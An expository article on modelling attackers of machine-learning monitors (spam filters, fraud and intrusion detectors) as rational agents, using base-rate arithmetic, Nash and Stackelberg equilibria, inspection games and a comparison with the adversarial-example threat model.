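# Modelling attackers on machine-learning monitors as rational agents who learn from detection

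## Monitors, attackers and the terms needed to describe them

A machine-learning monitor is a system that scores events or accounts and flags some of them, together with the people or rules that act on the flags. Email providers use monitors to catch spam, banks to catch payment fraud, and network operators to catch intrusions. Attackers usually have something to gain from getting past a monitor, but attacking takes money or effort. They often notice when a message bounces or an account closes, and some then change what they do. A strategic attacker chooses whether and how to attack by weighing the potential gain against the money and effort required and the chance of detection. Models of such attackers come from economics, game theory and computer science, and they can inform practical choices such as how strict to make a filter and which accounts a human analyst should look at.

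### From event to flag

An email provider's spam filter is an example of a monitor. Each incoming message is an event. Software reduces it to features, numbers such as the count of certain words, the age of the sender's domain or the volume of mail from the same address in the past hour. A model that the provider trained on old messages labelled "spam" or "legitimate" combines the features into one score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.8, the message gets a flag. A rule might then move the message to the junk folder, or an analyst might open a case. Anyone the filter observes who is not attacking is a benign user, including senders of newsletters and invoices, whose mail can look much like spam.

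Some monitors need no labelled attacks. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) distinguishes two ways of detecting computer break-ins. In signature detection, the operator decides in advance what bad behaviour looks like. In anomaly detection, software learns what is normal for a user or a machine and flags departures from it. Signature detection tends to miss new attacks. Anomaly detection is meant to catch them, but an attacker may be able to train the detector to treat the attacker's own activity as normal.

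Two rates measure how well any of these monitors separates attacks from benign events: the detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign events it flags. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, shows the simplest case, a single feature with a single threshold. Some benign events fall on the wrong side of the threshold and become false alarms, and some attacks fall on the other side and get through. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.8 the spam filter flags 80% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might raise the detection rate to 95% and the false-positive rate to 1%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs of rates for every threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the provider along the curve,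 towards more detection and more false alarms, whereas a better model raises the whole curve.

### Why most flags are false

When attacks are rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can make most of a monitor's flags false. Axelsson illustrated this with a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% then raises about 100 false alarms a day. Even if it catches both intrusions, only 2 of its 102 flags are real, or about 2%.

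The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With *b* for the share of events that are attacks (the base rate), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate,

share of flags that are real = *b*·*d* / (*b*·*d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*).

Here *b* is 0.00002, so false alarms dominate the denominator unless *f* is tiny as well. The share of flags that are real therefore depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. In Axelsson's calculation, making two-thirds of the flags real took perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% at the same false-positive rate lowers the share only to about 58%.

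It is harder to say how a given share of false alarms affects the people who read them. Axelsson knew of no experiments with security staff, so he borrowed from studies of operators in power stations and mills, which seemed to indicate that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its signals are false. He also repeats old security lore that an intruder should try an electronic alarm while the building is in normal use, because staff used to false alarms will react slowly. An intruder who follows that advice is already timing his attack according to the monitor's error rate. The calculation, however, takes two intrusions a day as given. Whether that number would change after the site tightened its detector depends on what one assumes about the intruders.

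### Three models of where attacks come from

The assumptions in use fall into three families, and an example with invented figures shows how much their predictions differ. A spammer sends a million messages a day. Sending costs 10 cents per thousand, and every thousand messages that reach an inbox bring in $1. The filter catches 80%, so 200,000 get through, and the spammer earns $200 a day and spends $100. The provider then tightens the filter to a detection rate of 95%.

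One family of models treats attacks as a fixed random process. Spam arrives at some rate and with some mix of features, and the filter influences neither. Machine learning usually starts from this view, which Loiseau identifies as the "iid assumption" that examples are independent and identically distributed, so tomorrow's messages come from the same source as the training data. If the filter improves, these models predict that a spammer who sends a million messages will keep sending a million, and that 50,000 will get through instead of 200,000.

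A different tradition assumes an opponent who does the worst possible thing within set limits. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of 2023, gives the standard form. Let *x* be the features of a message, *δ* a change to them, *c*(*δ*) the size or cost of the change and *ε* the largest change allowed. The filter *f* has parameters *θ*, and *l* measures the error between its output and the label the attacker wants, *y*, which here is "legitimate". The attacker solves

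minimise *l*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) over all *δ* with *c*(*δ*) ≤ *ε*.

The defender looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise the filter's error on the true labels when every training example has undergone its most damaging permitted change. Suppose the spammer may alter up to five words per message, and that some such edit would get 900,000 of the million messages past the old filter but only 700,000 past the new one. The predicted number of deliveries then falls by 200,000. This calculation leaves out the spammer's income and whether anyone would go to the trouble of making the edits. It also depends heavily on the limit chosen. Vorobeychik calls the usual cost functions highly stylised, and notes that researchers widely understand the most common ones to miss real constraints, such as the need for a malicious program to still work after its author has disguised it.

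The remaining family models the attacker as an agent with gains and costs. After the tightening, 50,000 delivered messages bring in $50 against $100 of sending costs, so a spammer who changes nothing loses $50 a day. Suppose he can pay a daily fee to have the messages reworded, which lowers the detection rate to 85% and raises revenue to $150. If the fee is $30, he makes $20 a day, so he pays it and 150,000 messages get through. If it is $60, he would lose $10 a day, so he stops sending and none get through. The fee is a manipulation cost, meaning what an attacker pays or gives up to change the monitor's input. Without rewording, sending stops being profitable at a detection rate of 90%, where revenue equals the sending costs. This rate is the deterrence threshold.

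So the same tightening leaves 50,000 deliveries, or 700,000, or 150,000, or none. A defender can use the worst-case model without knowing anything about the attacker's finances. Of the three models, only the agent model can predict that an attacker will give up, but it needs estimates of gains and costs that a provider will seldom have. It also needs some game theory to account for the provider's choices, since a provider that sees the spam stop may be tempted to loosen the filter again.

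### Payoffs and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the strategies open to each and a payoff for every combination of strategies. Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013), in *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy*, define a player's payoff as benefit minus cost. To turn the spam example into a game, let the provider choose each day between the lenient filter (80% detection) and the strict one (95%), while the spammer, who cannot see that day's setting in advance, either sends or stays away. Leave rewording aside. Suppose delivered spam costs the provider $1 per thousand messages in annoyed customers, and the legitimate mail lost to the strict filter costs it a further $50 a day. The daily payoffs in dollars are then:

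| | Spammer sends | Spammer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | provider −100, spammer −50 | provider −50, spammer 0 |
| Lenient filter | provider −200, spammer +100 | provider 0, spammer 0 |

A best response is the choice that maximises a player's payoff given what the other player does. The spammer's best response is to send if the filter is lenient and to stay away if it is strict.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium. If the spammer sends, the provider prefers the strict filter, but against a strict filter the spammer prefers to stay away. If he stays away, the provider prefers the lenient filter, to stop losing legitimate mail, but against a lenient filter the spammer prefers to send.

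Mixed strategies, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities, break this circle. If the provider runs the strict filter on two days in three, chosen at random, the spammer's average payoff from sending is two-thirds of −50 plus one-third of 100, which is zero, so he is indifferent between sending and not sending. If he sends on one day in three, also at random, the provider expects to lose about $67 a day under either setting and is indifferent too. These strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium. They produce an average detection rate of 90%, which is again the deterrence threshold.

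In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other best-responds. Suppose the provider credibly announces that it will run the strict filter at random on slightly more than two days in three. Sending spam then loses money on average, so the spammer sends none. The provider's only loss is the legitimate mail blocked on strict days, which costs it about $33 a day, half of what it lost without the commitment. This gain depends on the spammer knowing the policy and believing the provider will follow it, even on quiet days when breaking it would save the provider money.

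Manshaei and colleagues found that most security games in the literature have one attacker and one defender, and that the analyses usually treat the game as zero-sum, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses. The spam game is not zero-sum, because legitimate mail in the junk folder hurts the provider without helping the spammer. This harm is why constant strictness has a downside for the provider.

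### What "rational" means, and where the models come from

Calling the spammer rational means that he chooses consistently, given what he stands to gain and lose, though he may be misinformed. A spammer who believes the filter catches 80% of spam when it catches 95% will rationally keep sending at a loss until he learns otherwise from his returns. He may also care about things other than money. Someone who breaks into websites to win the admiration of friends can weigh that admiration against the risk of detection, just as a thief weighs cash.

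The economist Gary Becker made both points in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992). He described people as maximising welfare as they themselves conceive it, whether they are selfish, altruistic or spiteful, within the limits of imperfect memory and calculating capacity. He added that many people would not commit a crime even if it were profitable and they had no risk of being caught. He traced his interest in the subject to a day in the 1960s when he was late for a student's oral examination in New York. He weighed the chance and size of a parking ticket against the price of a parking lot, and parked illegally on the street. As he walked away from the car, he realised that the city had probably made a similar calculation about drivers like him when it decided how often to inspect.

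The essay that followed in 1968, which appears in a later collection as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. The comparison with other activities matters for deterrence. If the spammer could earn $40 a day at something else, he would quit once the detection rate passed 86%, well before sending became unprofitable. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

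*p*·*U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·*U*(*Y*),

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* the income from the offence, *f* the punishment expressed in money (no longer the false-positive rate or the filter) and *U* the offender's utility function. Raising either *p* or *f* lowers the sum, and so should lower the number of offences. Which of the two deters more depends on the offender's taste for risk. Raising *p* by some percentage while cutting *f* by the same percentage leaves the average penalty where it was, and it discourages only those offenders who like to gamble. Becker cites estimates from American state data on seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. That is evidence about burglary and robbery in the 1960s, and it would be rash to read it across to spam. The distinction between *p* and *f* does carry over, though: a filter that merely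 discards a message imposes almost no punishment beyond the lost sale, whereas one that closes the account adds a real *f*.

Arms control researchers had reached similar ideas separately. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Ordinary sampling theory was inadequate because the inspected country might tamper with the population from which the samples come. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes the resulting game, in which the inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods and the other side, which can count the visits, cheats in at most one. Both sides must randomise. In 1966 Michael Maschler added an idea now known as "inspector leadership". An inspector who can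 commit to the randomised schedule does better than one who cannot, because the other side then behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. The spam provider's announcement works on the same principle.

This line of work also changed what counts as success. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. By that standard, a monitor that flags nobody may be deterring every attack or may be useless, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of flags alone.

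Machine-learning researchers took up the problem later. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume that the data doesn't depend on what the data miner does, while spammers and fraudsters actively manipulate it. A classifier could therefore degrade quickly after deployment, and the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding it by hand. Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game between the classifier and an adversary. According to Vorobeychik, the field of adversarial machine learning grew out of such work on spam, intrusions and malware. From the mid-2010s it expanded to image recognition, where much of the interest was in noise too faint for a person to see.

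## What goes wrong when attacks are treated as a fixed rate

A common way to set a monitor's threshold is to estimate how often attacks occur, assign a loss to each kind of error and choose the setting with the lowest expected loss. This applies decision theory, the study of how one person should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, reported that many firms configure their detectors this way. The method treats attacks as a fixed random process, which can lead to large losses when the attackers are strategic.

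### Setting the threshold from past attacks

Consider an invented example. A payment company screens its users for fraud once a month. Of these users, 5% are potential attackers, who commit fraud whenever it pays, and the other 95% never do. A fraud costs the attacker $20 to prepare. It brings in $100 if the monitor misses it and loses him $60 if the monitor catches it, for instance because the company seizes his balance. With *q* for the detection rate, the attacker's expected payoff is

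100(1 − *q*) − 60*q* − 20 = 80 − 160*q*.

The payoff reaches zero at *q* = 0.5, which is the deterrence threshold. In general, this threshold is (gain − cost) / (gain + loss), so the company can deter fraud with a lower detection rate if it makes fraud more expensive to prepare or takes more from the people it catches.

Each false alarm costs the company $5 and each missed attack $100. The false-positive rate is *q*², so a monitor that catches half of all attacks also flags a quarter of benign users. This curve keeps the arithmetic short, though a real payment company would want a much better monitor. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, derive a family of such curves by assuming that a monitor's scores follow exponential distributions, with many low scores and a long tail of high ones. The curve here is the case where attackers score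 twice as high as benign users on average.

If a share *a* of users attacks, the company's expected cost per user is

5(1 − *a*)*q*² + 100*a*(1 − *q*),

where the first term is the cost of false alarms and the second the cost of missed attacks. Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives the cheapest detection rate, *q* = 10*a*/(1 − *a*).

The company's records show an attack rate of 2%. This estimate could be too low. If the old threshold caught 40% of attacks and the company counted only the frauds it caught, a true attack rate of 5% would appear in the records as 2%. Using the 2% estimate leads to *q* = 0.204, a false-positive rate of about 4% and an expected cost of $1.80 per user.

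At that detection rate a fraud earns the attacker about $47 on average, so everyone who can attack does. The attack rate is 5%, and the company pays $4.18 per user, more than twice what it budgeted.

Better measurement alone would not have fixed the forecast. If the company had known that 5% of users were attacking, it would have set *q* at 0.526. Attackers would then have lost about $4 per fraud on average, so the potential attackers would have stopped, and the company would have had an attack rate of zero with a threshold designed for 5%.

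### Where neither side wants to move

Suppose now that attackers cannot see the threshold before they act, but understand the company's costs well enough to predict its choice. If all of them attack, the company's best response is a threshold of 0.526, at which they would do better not to attack. If none attack, its best response is to flag nobody, and attackers would then gain a lot by attacking. A Nash equilibrium must lie between these extremes, where attackers are indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and the company cannot do better by changing its threshold.

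Attackers are indifferent only if *q* = 0.5. The company will choose 0.5 only if 10*a*/(1 − *a*) = 0.5, which gives *a* = 1/21, or 4.76%. So each potential attacker attacks with a probability of about 95%. False alarms cost the company $1.19 per user and missed attacks cost it $2.38, for a total of $3.57. The company can put its threshold anywhere on the curve, so it does not need to randomise as the spam provider does between its two settings.

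The company's detection rate has more than doubled, but its costs have fallen by only 15%. Nearly all the potential attackers still attack because the company will accept flagging a quarter of its benign users only if there are enough attacks to justify it. The attackers know that the company would loosen its monitoring if there were fewer attacks.

### The value of commitment

The company does much better if it can announce a threshold and stick to it. At *q* = 0.51, a fraud would lose the attacker $1.60 on average, so nobody attempts one. The company then pays only for false alarms, which cost 5 × 0.51², or $1.30, per user. As *q* falls towards 0.5, the cost approaches $1.25, about a third of what the company pays in the Nash equilibrium.

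| | Detection rate | Users who attack | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company expects from past data | 20.4% | 2% | $1.80 |
| What it gets with that threshold | 20.4% | 5% | $4.18 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 4.76% | $3.57 |
| Commitment | just above 50% | none | about $1.25 |

If potential attackers made up less than about 1.3% of users, the company would do better to accept the losses from attacks than to deter them, because false alarms would cost almost the same however few people it deterred.

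Those false alarms are also why commitment is necessary. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows this with a treaty inspector and a state that might cheat. When the inspector never raises a false alarm and inspections cost nothing, a high enough detection rate keeps the state honest in equilibrium. Once false alarms do some harm, an inspector facing an honest state would rather not inspect at all, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Avenhaus restores it by letting the inspector announce a false-alarm rate in advance. The inspector's payoff jumps up at the rate where the state becomes indifferent between cheating and complying, so the inspector announces that rate.

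In his model, the state also loses something when it complies but still sets off an alarm. The threshold example leaves this loss out. Suppose that the company seizes $60 from everyone it flags, guilty or not. A potential attacker who stays honest now has an expected payoff of −60*q*², which equals the expected payoff from attacking, 80 − 160*q*, at *q* = 2/3. The deterrence threshold rises from 50% to 67%, and the cost of commitment from $1.25 to $2.22, because the risk of being punished anyway makes honesty less attractive.

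### Refitting to the latest data

Few operators keep the same estimate of the attack rate forever. Suppose the payment company learns each month's full attack rate from customers' complaints and uses it to set the next month's threshold. Suppose also that attackers notice each change immediately.

In the first month *q* is 0.204 and all the potential attackers attack. The company sees an attack rate of 5% and raises *q* to 0.526, and the attacks stop. It then sees a rate of zero, concludes that the monitor produces only false alarms, and switches it off. Everybody attacks again. From then on the company alternates between months that cost $1.39 and months that cost $5.00, an average of $3.19. This is less than the cost of the Nash equilibrium, because the attackers stay away every other month, but it is still two and a half times the cost of holding the threshold just above 0.5.

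The cycle is smoother if the company averages all the monthly rates it has seen, counting the original 2% as one month. Everyone then attacks for twelve months before the threshold passes 0.5. After that, the attackers pause in about one month out of 21, and the company's average cost settles at $3.57, the equilibrium figure.

Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, found a comparable pattern in a model of security budgets. A firm that estimates hackers' effort from past observations gradually closes the gap between the decision-theoretic and game-theoretic results. The way it learns determines how fast the gap closes and how much the firm loses in the meantime. In their model, the firm earns most when it moves before the hacker. In the threshold example, no amount of averaging gets the company to $1.25, because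 staying there requires keeping the threshold unchanged after a month without fraud.

### The comparison by Cavusoglu and Raghunathan

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan first compared the two approaches for intrusion detectors. A year later, *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004) extended the comparison to fraud-detection software in areas such as financial services, tax and auditing. The model adds people who check the software's work. The firm picks a point on the software's ROC curve and two probabilities of manual investigation, one for users the software flags and one for users it passes. An investigation costs *c*, and an undetected fraud costs *d*. The user gains *μ* from a fraud and pays a penalty *β* if an investigation exposes it, so he stays honest when his overall chance of exposure is above *μ*/*β*. In the threshold example, *μ* is 80 and *β* is 160. When the firm moves first,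 the solution is to set the detection rate at *μ*/*β* and investigate every flagged user and nobody else.

They found that in most cases a firm pays less if it configures its software with game theory, because decision theory often sets the detection rate too high or too low. But if users choose without seeing the configuration and the two methods recommend sufficiently similar settings, decision theory costs the same or less.

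Ignoring the attackers' reactions can sometimes save money, as the threshold example shows. A company that puts the attack rate at 5% sets *q* at 0.526. Its mistaken belief that the rate is fixed commits it to that *q* until the next refit, so the attackers stay away and the company pays $1.39 instead of the equilibrium's $3.57. Any estimate between about 4.8% and 7.8% costs the company less than the equilibrium. Below that range everyone attacks, and above it the false alarms cost more than the equilibrium does.

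Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concede that the game-theoretic approach needs figures for users' gains and penalties, which are difficult to estimate, whereas the decision-theoretic approach needs only the probability of an attack, which is easier to obtain. This is a serious limitation. If a successful fraud against the payment company actually brings in $150, the deterrence threshold is 62%. If the company has committed to 51%, it deters nobody and pays $3.69 per user instead of $1.30.

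Overestimating the attacker's gain, however, tends to cost less than underestimating it. A company that chose 65% to be safe would pay $2.11 whether the gain was $100 or $150, and any commitment from just above the true threshold up to about 84% costs less than the $3.57 of the original equilibrium. A rough upper estimate of the gain may therefore be enough, even without methods designed for unknown payoffs. The attack probability used in decision theory is easier to measure, but it describes what attackers did under the old threshold.

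### How a detector can increase attacks

The same framework led to the more surprising claim that installing a detector can leave a firm worse off even if the detector is free. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) showed that an intrusion detector has a positive value only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. Below that value, the detector encourages hacking. In the version of the model that Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu work through, the critical value is *μ*/*β*.

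An example helps show why. The attacker's payoff is still 80 minus 160 times his chance of exposure, but now any user might attack. An attack does $100 of damage, and an investigation costs $8 and recovers $80 of the damage if the user is an attacker. Neither side can commit in advance to what it will do.

Without a detector, the staff investigate users at random. An investigation breaks even when 10% of users are attackers, since 10% of $80 is $8. In equilibrium, 10% of users attack, and the staff investigate half of all users, which leaves attackers indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The firm loses $10 per user.

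Now the firm installs a detector that flags 40% of attackers and 16% of benign users. If the staff investigate only flagged users, an attacker has just a 40% chance of being caught, so attacking is still worthwhile unless they also investigate some unflagged users. Each investigation costs $8, and spending that on an unflagged user is worthwhile only if 10% of unflagged users are attackers. Because the detector flags attackers more often than benign users, the share of attackers among all users must then be higher, at 13.5%. The staff investigate a third of users instead of half, but the extra attacks outweigh the saving, and the firm's loss rises to $10.69.

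A detector that flags 60% of attackers and 36% of benign users has the opposite effect. The staff can expose half of the attackers by looking only at flagged users, and the work pays for itself if at least 10% of those users are attackers. Because attackers are more common among flagged users than elsewhere, this requires only 6.25% of all users to be attackers, and the loss falls to $6.25.

In all three cases an attacker's chance of exposure is 50%. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan accordingly attribute the positive value of a detector to deterrence rather than to better detection itself. They also show that a firm never loses by installing a detector that it configures optimally for the hackers it faces. In the numerical example, the best setting is a detection rate of 50%, where the attack share is 5.3%. At a detection rate slightly below 50%, the attack share is about 14%.

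Their earlier conference paper, *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002), maps the harmful region and finds that it shrinks as the detector's error rates fall. Firms with more to lose from an intrusion are more likely to benefit from a detector, but those in the harmful region lose more than others. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu add a firewall to the model. A badly configured firewall and a badly configured detector can each help a firm on its own but together leave it worse off than it would be with only one.

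These results describe equilibria, and they depend on staff investigating a case only when that case is worth investigating. A firm that could commit its staff to a fixed investigation schedule could ignore a weak detector and do no worse than before. It is an open question whether real security teams adjust as finely as the model requires, or whether attackers notice when they do.

### What a better decision tree can do

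In *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) object to the contrast between decision theory and game theory. They argue that Cavusoglu and Raghunathan compared game theory with a naive form of decision analysis, and that a careful analyst can often reach the game-theoretic answer with the ordinary tools of decision analysis.

The main tool is the decision tree, which has decision nodes, where the analyst's client chooses, and chance nodes, where something uncertain happens with stated probabilities. The analyst starts from the payoffs at the tips and works backwards to find the best choice. In the naive tree for the payment company, every threshold leads to a chance node with the same 2% probability of attack. Van Binsbergen and Marx would have the analyst draw a second tree for the attacker, solve it for each threshold, and copy the answers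 into the company's chance nodes. The probability of attack is then 5% on every branch with *q* below 0.5 and zero on every branch with *q* above 0.5. Working backwards now gives a threshold just above 0.5 and a cost of about $1.25.

The proof covers any game in which one player moves first and the other sees the move, as long as the second player has a single best response to each possible first move. Each equilibrium of such a game in which neither player randomises has a matching pair of decision trees. The same is true of equilibria without randomising in games with simultaneous moves.

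The trees also work when a change affects only the other player. In one example, a firm chooses a product design before its rival does. Altering a number that appears only in the rival's profits is enough to change the first firm's best design. An ordinary sensitivity analysis shows this as long as the analyst alters the number in both trees.

The condition of a single best response fails at one point in the threshold example, *q* = 0.5, where attackers are indifferent. Van Binsbergen and Marx make a technical correction to the 2004 paper on this point. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan had looked for the cheapest configuration at which users strictly prefer honesty, but none exists, because for every detection rate above 0.5 there is a slightly lower one that is cheaper and still deters fraud. In equilibrium, the detection rate is exactly 0.5 and users commit no fraud, even though they would do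 no worse by attempting it. If any of them did, the firm would gain by raising its detection rate slightly. The correction changes little in practice, since a company that can adjust its detection rate only in steps of one percentage point would choose 51%.

Van Binsbergen and Marx seem to be right that decision analysis does not require a fixed attack rate. But their remedy still requires information about the attacker. The company has to know the probability of attack at thresholds it has never used, and its records cover only the thresholds it has used. They acknowledge that game theory still helps here, because it suggests how the decision maker should form beliefs about the other side.

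### The inspection game

The equivalence becomes strained when neither side sees the other's move and the only equilibrium involves randomising. Van Binsbergen and Marx illustrate this with a textbook inspection game between a firm and a worker. Working costs the worker *g* in effort and produces output worth *v*. The firm pays a wage *w* unless it catches the worker shirking, and an inspection costs it *h*. The wage is larger than the cost of effort, which is larger than the cost of an inspection. With *g* = 40, *v* = 200, *w* = 100 and *h* = 10, the payoffs in dollars are:

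| | Worker shirks | Worker works |
|---|---|---|
| Firm inspects | firm −10, worker 0 | firm 90, worker 60 |
| Firm does not inspect | firm −100, worker 100 | firm 100, worker 60 |

The best responses form a cycle, as in the spam game. To find the equilibrium, let *y* be the probability of an inspection. A worker who shirks keeps the wage only if there is no inspection, so he expects *w*(1 − *y*), against *w* − *g* for working. The two are equal when *y* = *g*/*w*, here 40%. Let *x* be the probability of shirking. An inspection always costs *h* and saves the wage with probability *x*, so the firm is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when *x* = *h*/*w*, here 10%. The firm's expected payoff is $80.

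Each side's probability therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. The firm has to inspect at the rate that leaves the worker indifferent between shirking and working. Otherwise the worker would settle on one of them, and the firm would no longer have a reason to randomise. That rate depends on the worker's effort and wage, not on the firm's inspection costs. If inspections become half as expensive, the firm still inspects 40% of the time, but shirking falls to 5%. If the work becomes more unpleasant and *g* rises to 50, shirking stays at 10% and inspections rise to 50%.

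If a worker caught shirking also pays a $100 fine to somebody other than the firm, the inspection rate drops to 20% and shirking stays the same. In Becker's model of crime, a heavier punishment reduces offences because the probability of conviction does not change in response, whereas here the firm responds by inspecting less.

A pair of decision trees can represent this equilibrium if the analyst allows each player to randomise, but finding it is harder because each tree's solution depends on the other's. The analyst can guess a probability of shirking, solve the firm's tree, use the answer to solve the worker's tree, and repeat. If the guess is above 10%, the firm always inspects, so the worker never shirks, so the firm never inspects, so the worker always shirks. This process may not converge, and van Binsbergen and Marx accept that it isn't part of standard decision analysis. The payment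 company runs the same loop on real users when it refits every month.

If the firm can commit to an inspection rate, the problem can again be solved with a tree. When the firm announces that it will inspect slightly more than 40% of the time, the worker always works, and the firm's payoff rises from $80 to about $96.

At least one inspection game has been compared with real accounts. Avenhaus modelled ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer had complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In his model, the operator should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, so a fare of 3 and a fine of 60 would mean checking 5%. Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule. The model also predicts that, in equilibrium, enough passengers dodge the fare for the fines to cover the cost of the checks exactly, and this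 was out by a factor of two. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not truly random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work, and that the inspectors paid too little attention to differences in when and how often people travel. However, low income from fines does not necessarily mean that the policy is bad. An operator that convinced passengers it would check slightly more often than the rule requires would collect no fines, but on Avenhaus's payoffs it would be practically no worse off, because those passengers would be paying their fares.

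## How an attacker with incentives differs from the adversarial-example attacker

Fare dodgers and the fraudsters in the payment example decide only whether to break the rules. Someone attacking a machine-learning monitor can also disguise what he submits, for instance by rewording a message until the spam filter passes it. Most research on such disguises concerns adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The attacker in that research is the worst-case opponent described earlier, who can change an input only by a limited amount but has no payoffs.

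### The standard threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the standard one as a single optimisation problem. As in the earlier formula, *x* is the input (here an image), *δ* the attacker's change, *ε* the largest change allowed and *θ* the model's parameters, but *y* is now the correct label. The loss *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) grows as the model's output moves away from that label. The designer solves

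minimise over *θ*: E[ max over *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

where E is the average over the data and ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change. Mądry and colleagues measured size by the largest change to any one pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once as long as none moves by more than *ε*.

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack. The attacker starts from a random point in the permitted range and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. He takes a step in that direction, returns to the permitted range if the step has left it, and repeats. The designer trains the model on the altered inputs, which is called adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues used it to build a network that classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small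 colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%.

This approach is attractive because it aims for a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's identity or goals. If the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted attack can succeed.

### What the attacker wants

The formula counts every error as a win for the attacker, including a false alarm on a benign input. Suppose 50 spam messages score up to one unit above a filter's threshold and 1,000 legitimate messages score up to one unit below it. If the attacker can move any score by one unit, the worst case is 1,050 errors. But the spammer only wants his own 50 messages delivered, and the senders of the other 1,000 have no reason to alter their mail so that it gets marked as spam.

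A model with incentives assigns each sender a payoff for each label, so it leaves out the 1,000 errors that nobody would cause on purpose. This affects training because a filter that must withstand attacks in both directions usually loses some accuracy on ordinary mail.

### Where the limit on changes comes from

The standard model takes *ε*, the limit on the size of the change, as given. When the attacker has payoffs, they determine the limit. Suppose that getting a message past the filter is worth 100 to a spammer and that each unit of change costs him 60. If the message needs a change of size *d*, disguising it earns him 100 − 60*d*, which is positive only if *d* is below 100/60, or about 1.67. He therefore behaves as if he had a limit of 1.67 units. In general, the limit is the value of success divided by the cost per unit of change.

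Within the limit, he still behaves differently from the standard attacker. If a change of one unit is enough, he makes only that change and keeps 40, whereas the standard attacker continues until the loss is as large as *ε* allows.

A disguise can also weaken the attack. A misspelt advertisement, for example, persuades fewer readers. If the disguise halves the value of getting through, the spammer moves at most 50/60, or 0.83 units. If the attack instead loses 30 in value per unit of change, he moves at most 100/90, or 1.11 units. Without this damage, an alternative job that pays 40 would reduce his limit from 1.67 units to 1.

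Most inputs have several features, and some are cheaper to change than others. Suppose rewording costs 10 per unit and making an account look older costs 60. For a prize of 100 the spammer would pay for up to 10 units of rewording, or 1.67 units of account age, or four units of rewording and one of age. With *c*ⱼ for the unit cost of feature *j* and *V* for the value of success, the changes worth making are those with

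*c*₁|*δ*₁| + *c*₂|*δ*₂| + … ≤ *V*.

Under the pixel rule, by contrast, only the attacker's largest single change counts, and he can make every other change up to that size without penalty. That may be reasonable for faint noise in an image, but it poorly describes a fraudster who has to buy each old account and stolen card separately.

The monitor's operator can influence the limit because it depends on costs. Relying on features that cost 120 per unit to change, instead of 60, lowers the limit as much as halving the value of the attack would. The limit also varies between attackers. At 60 per unit, one who values a delivery at 1,000 would move up to 16.7 units. Equilibrium models of classification let the operator account for these movements when choosing its rule.

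### Knowledge, retries and the choice to stay out

The standard adversarial-example attacker usually knows the model's parameters, since he needs them to compute the gradient. He faces no penalty if he fails, and he always attacks. An attacker with incentives acts on his beliefs about the monitor, which can deter him from attacking.

Suppose the spammer earns 100 if his message gets through, and knows that it needs a change of either 0.9 or 1.8 units, with equal probability. A change of 0.9 costs 54 and succeeds half the time, for an average loss of 4. A change of 1.8 always succeeds but costs 108, for a loss of 8. So he sends nothing, although he would make 46 if he knew that 0.9 was enough.

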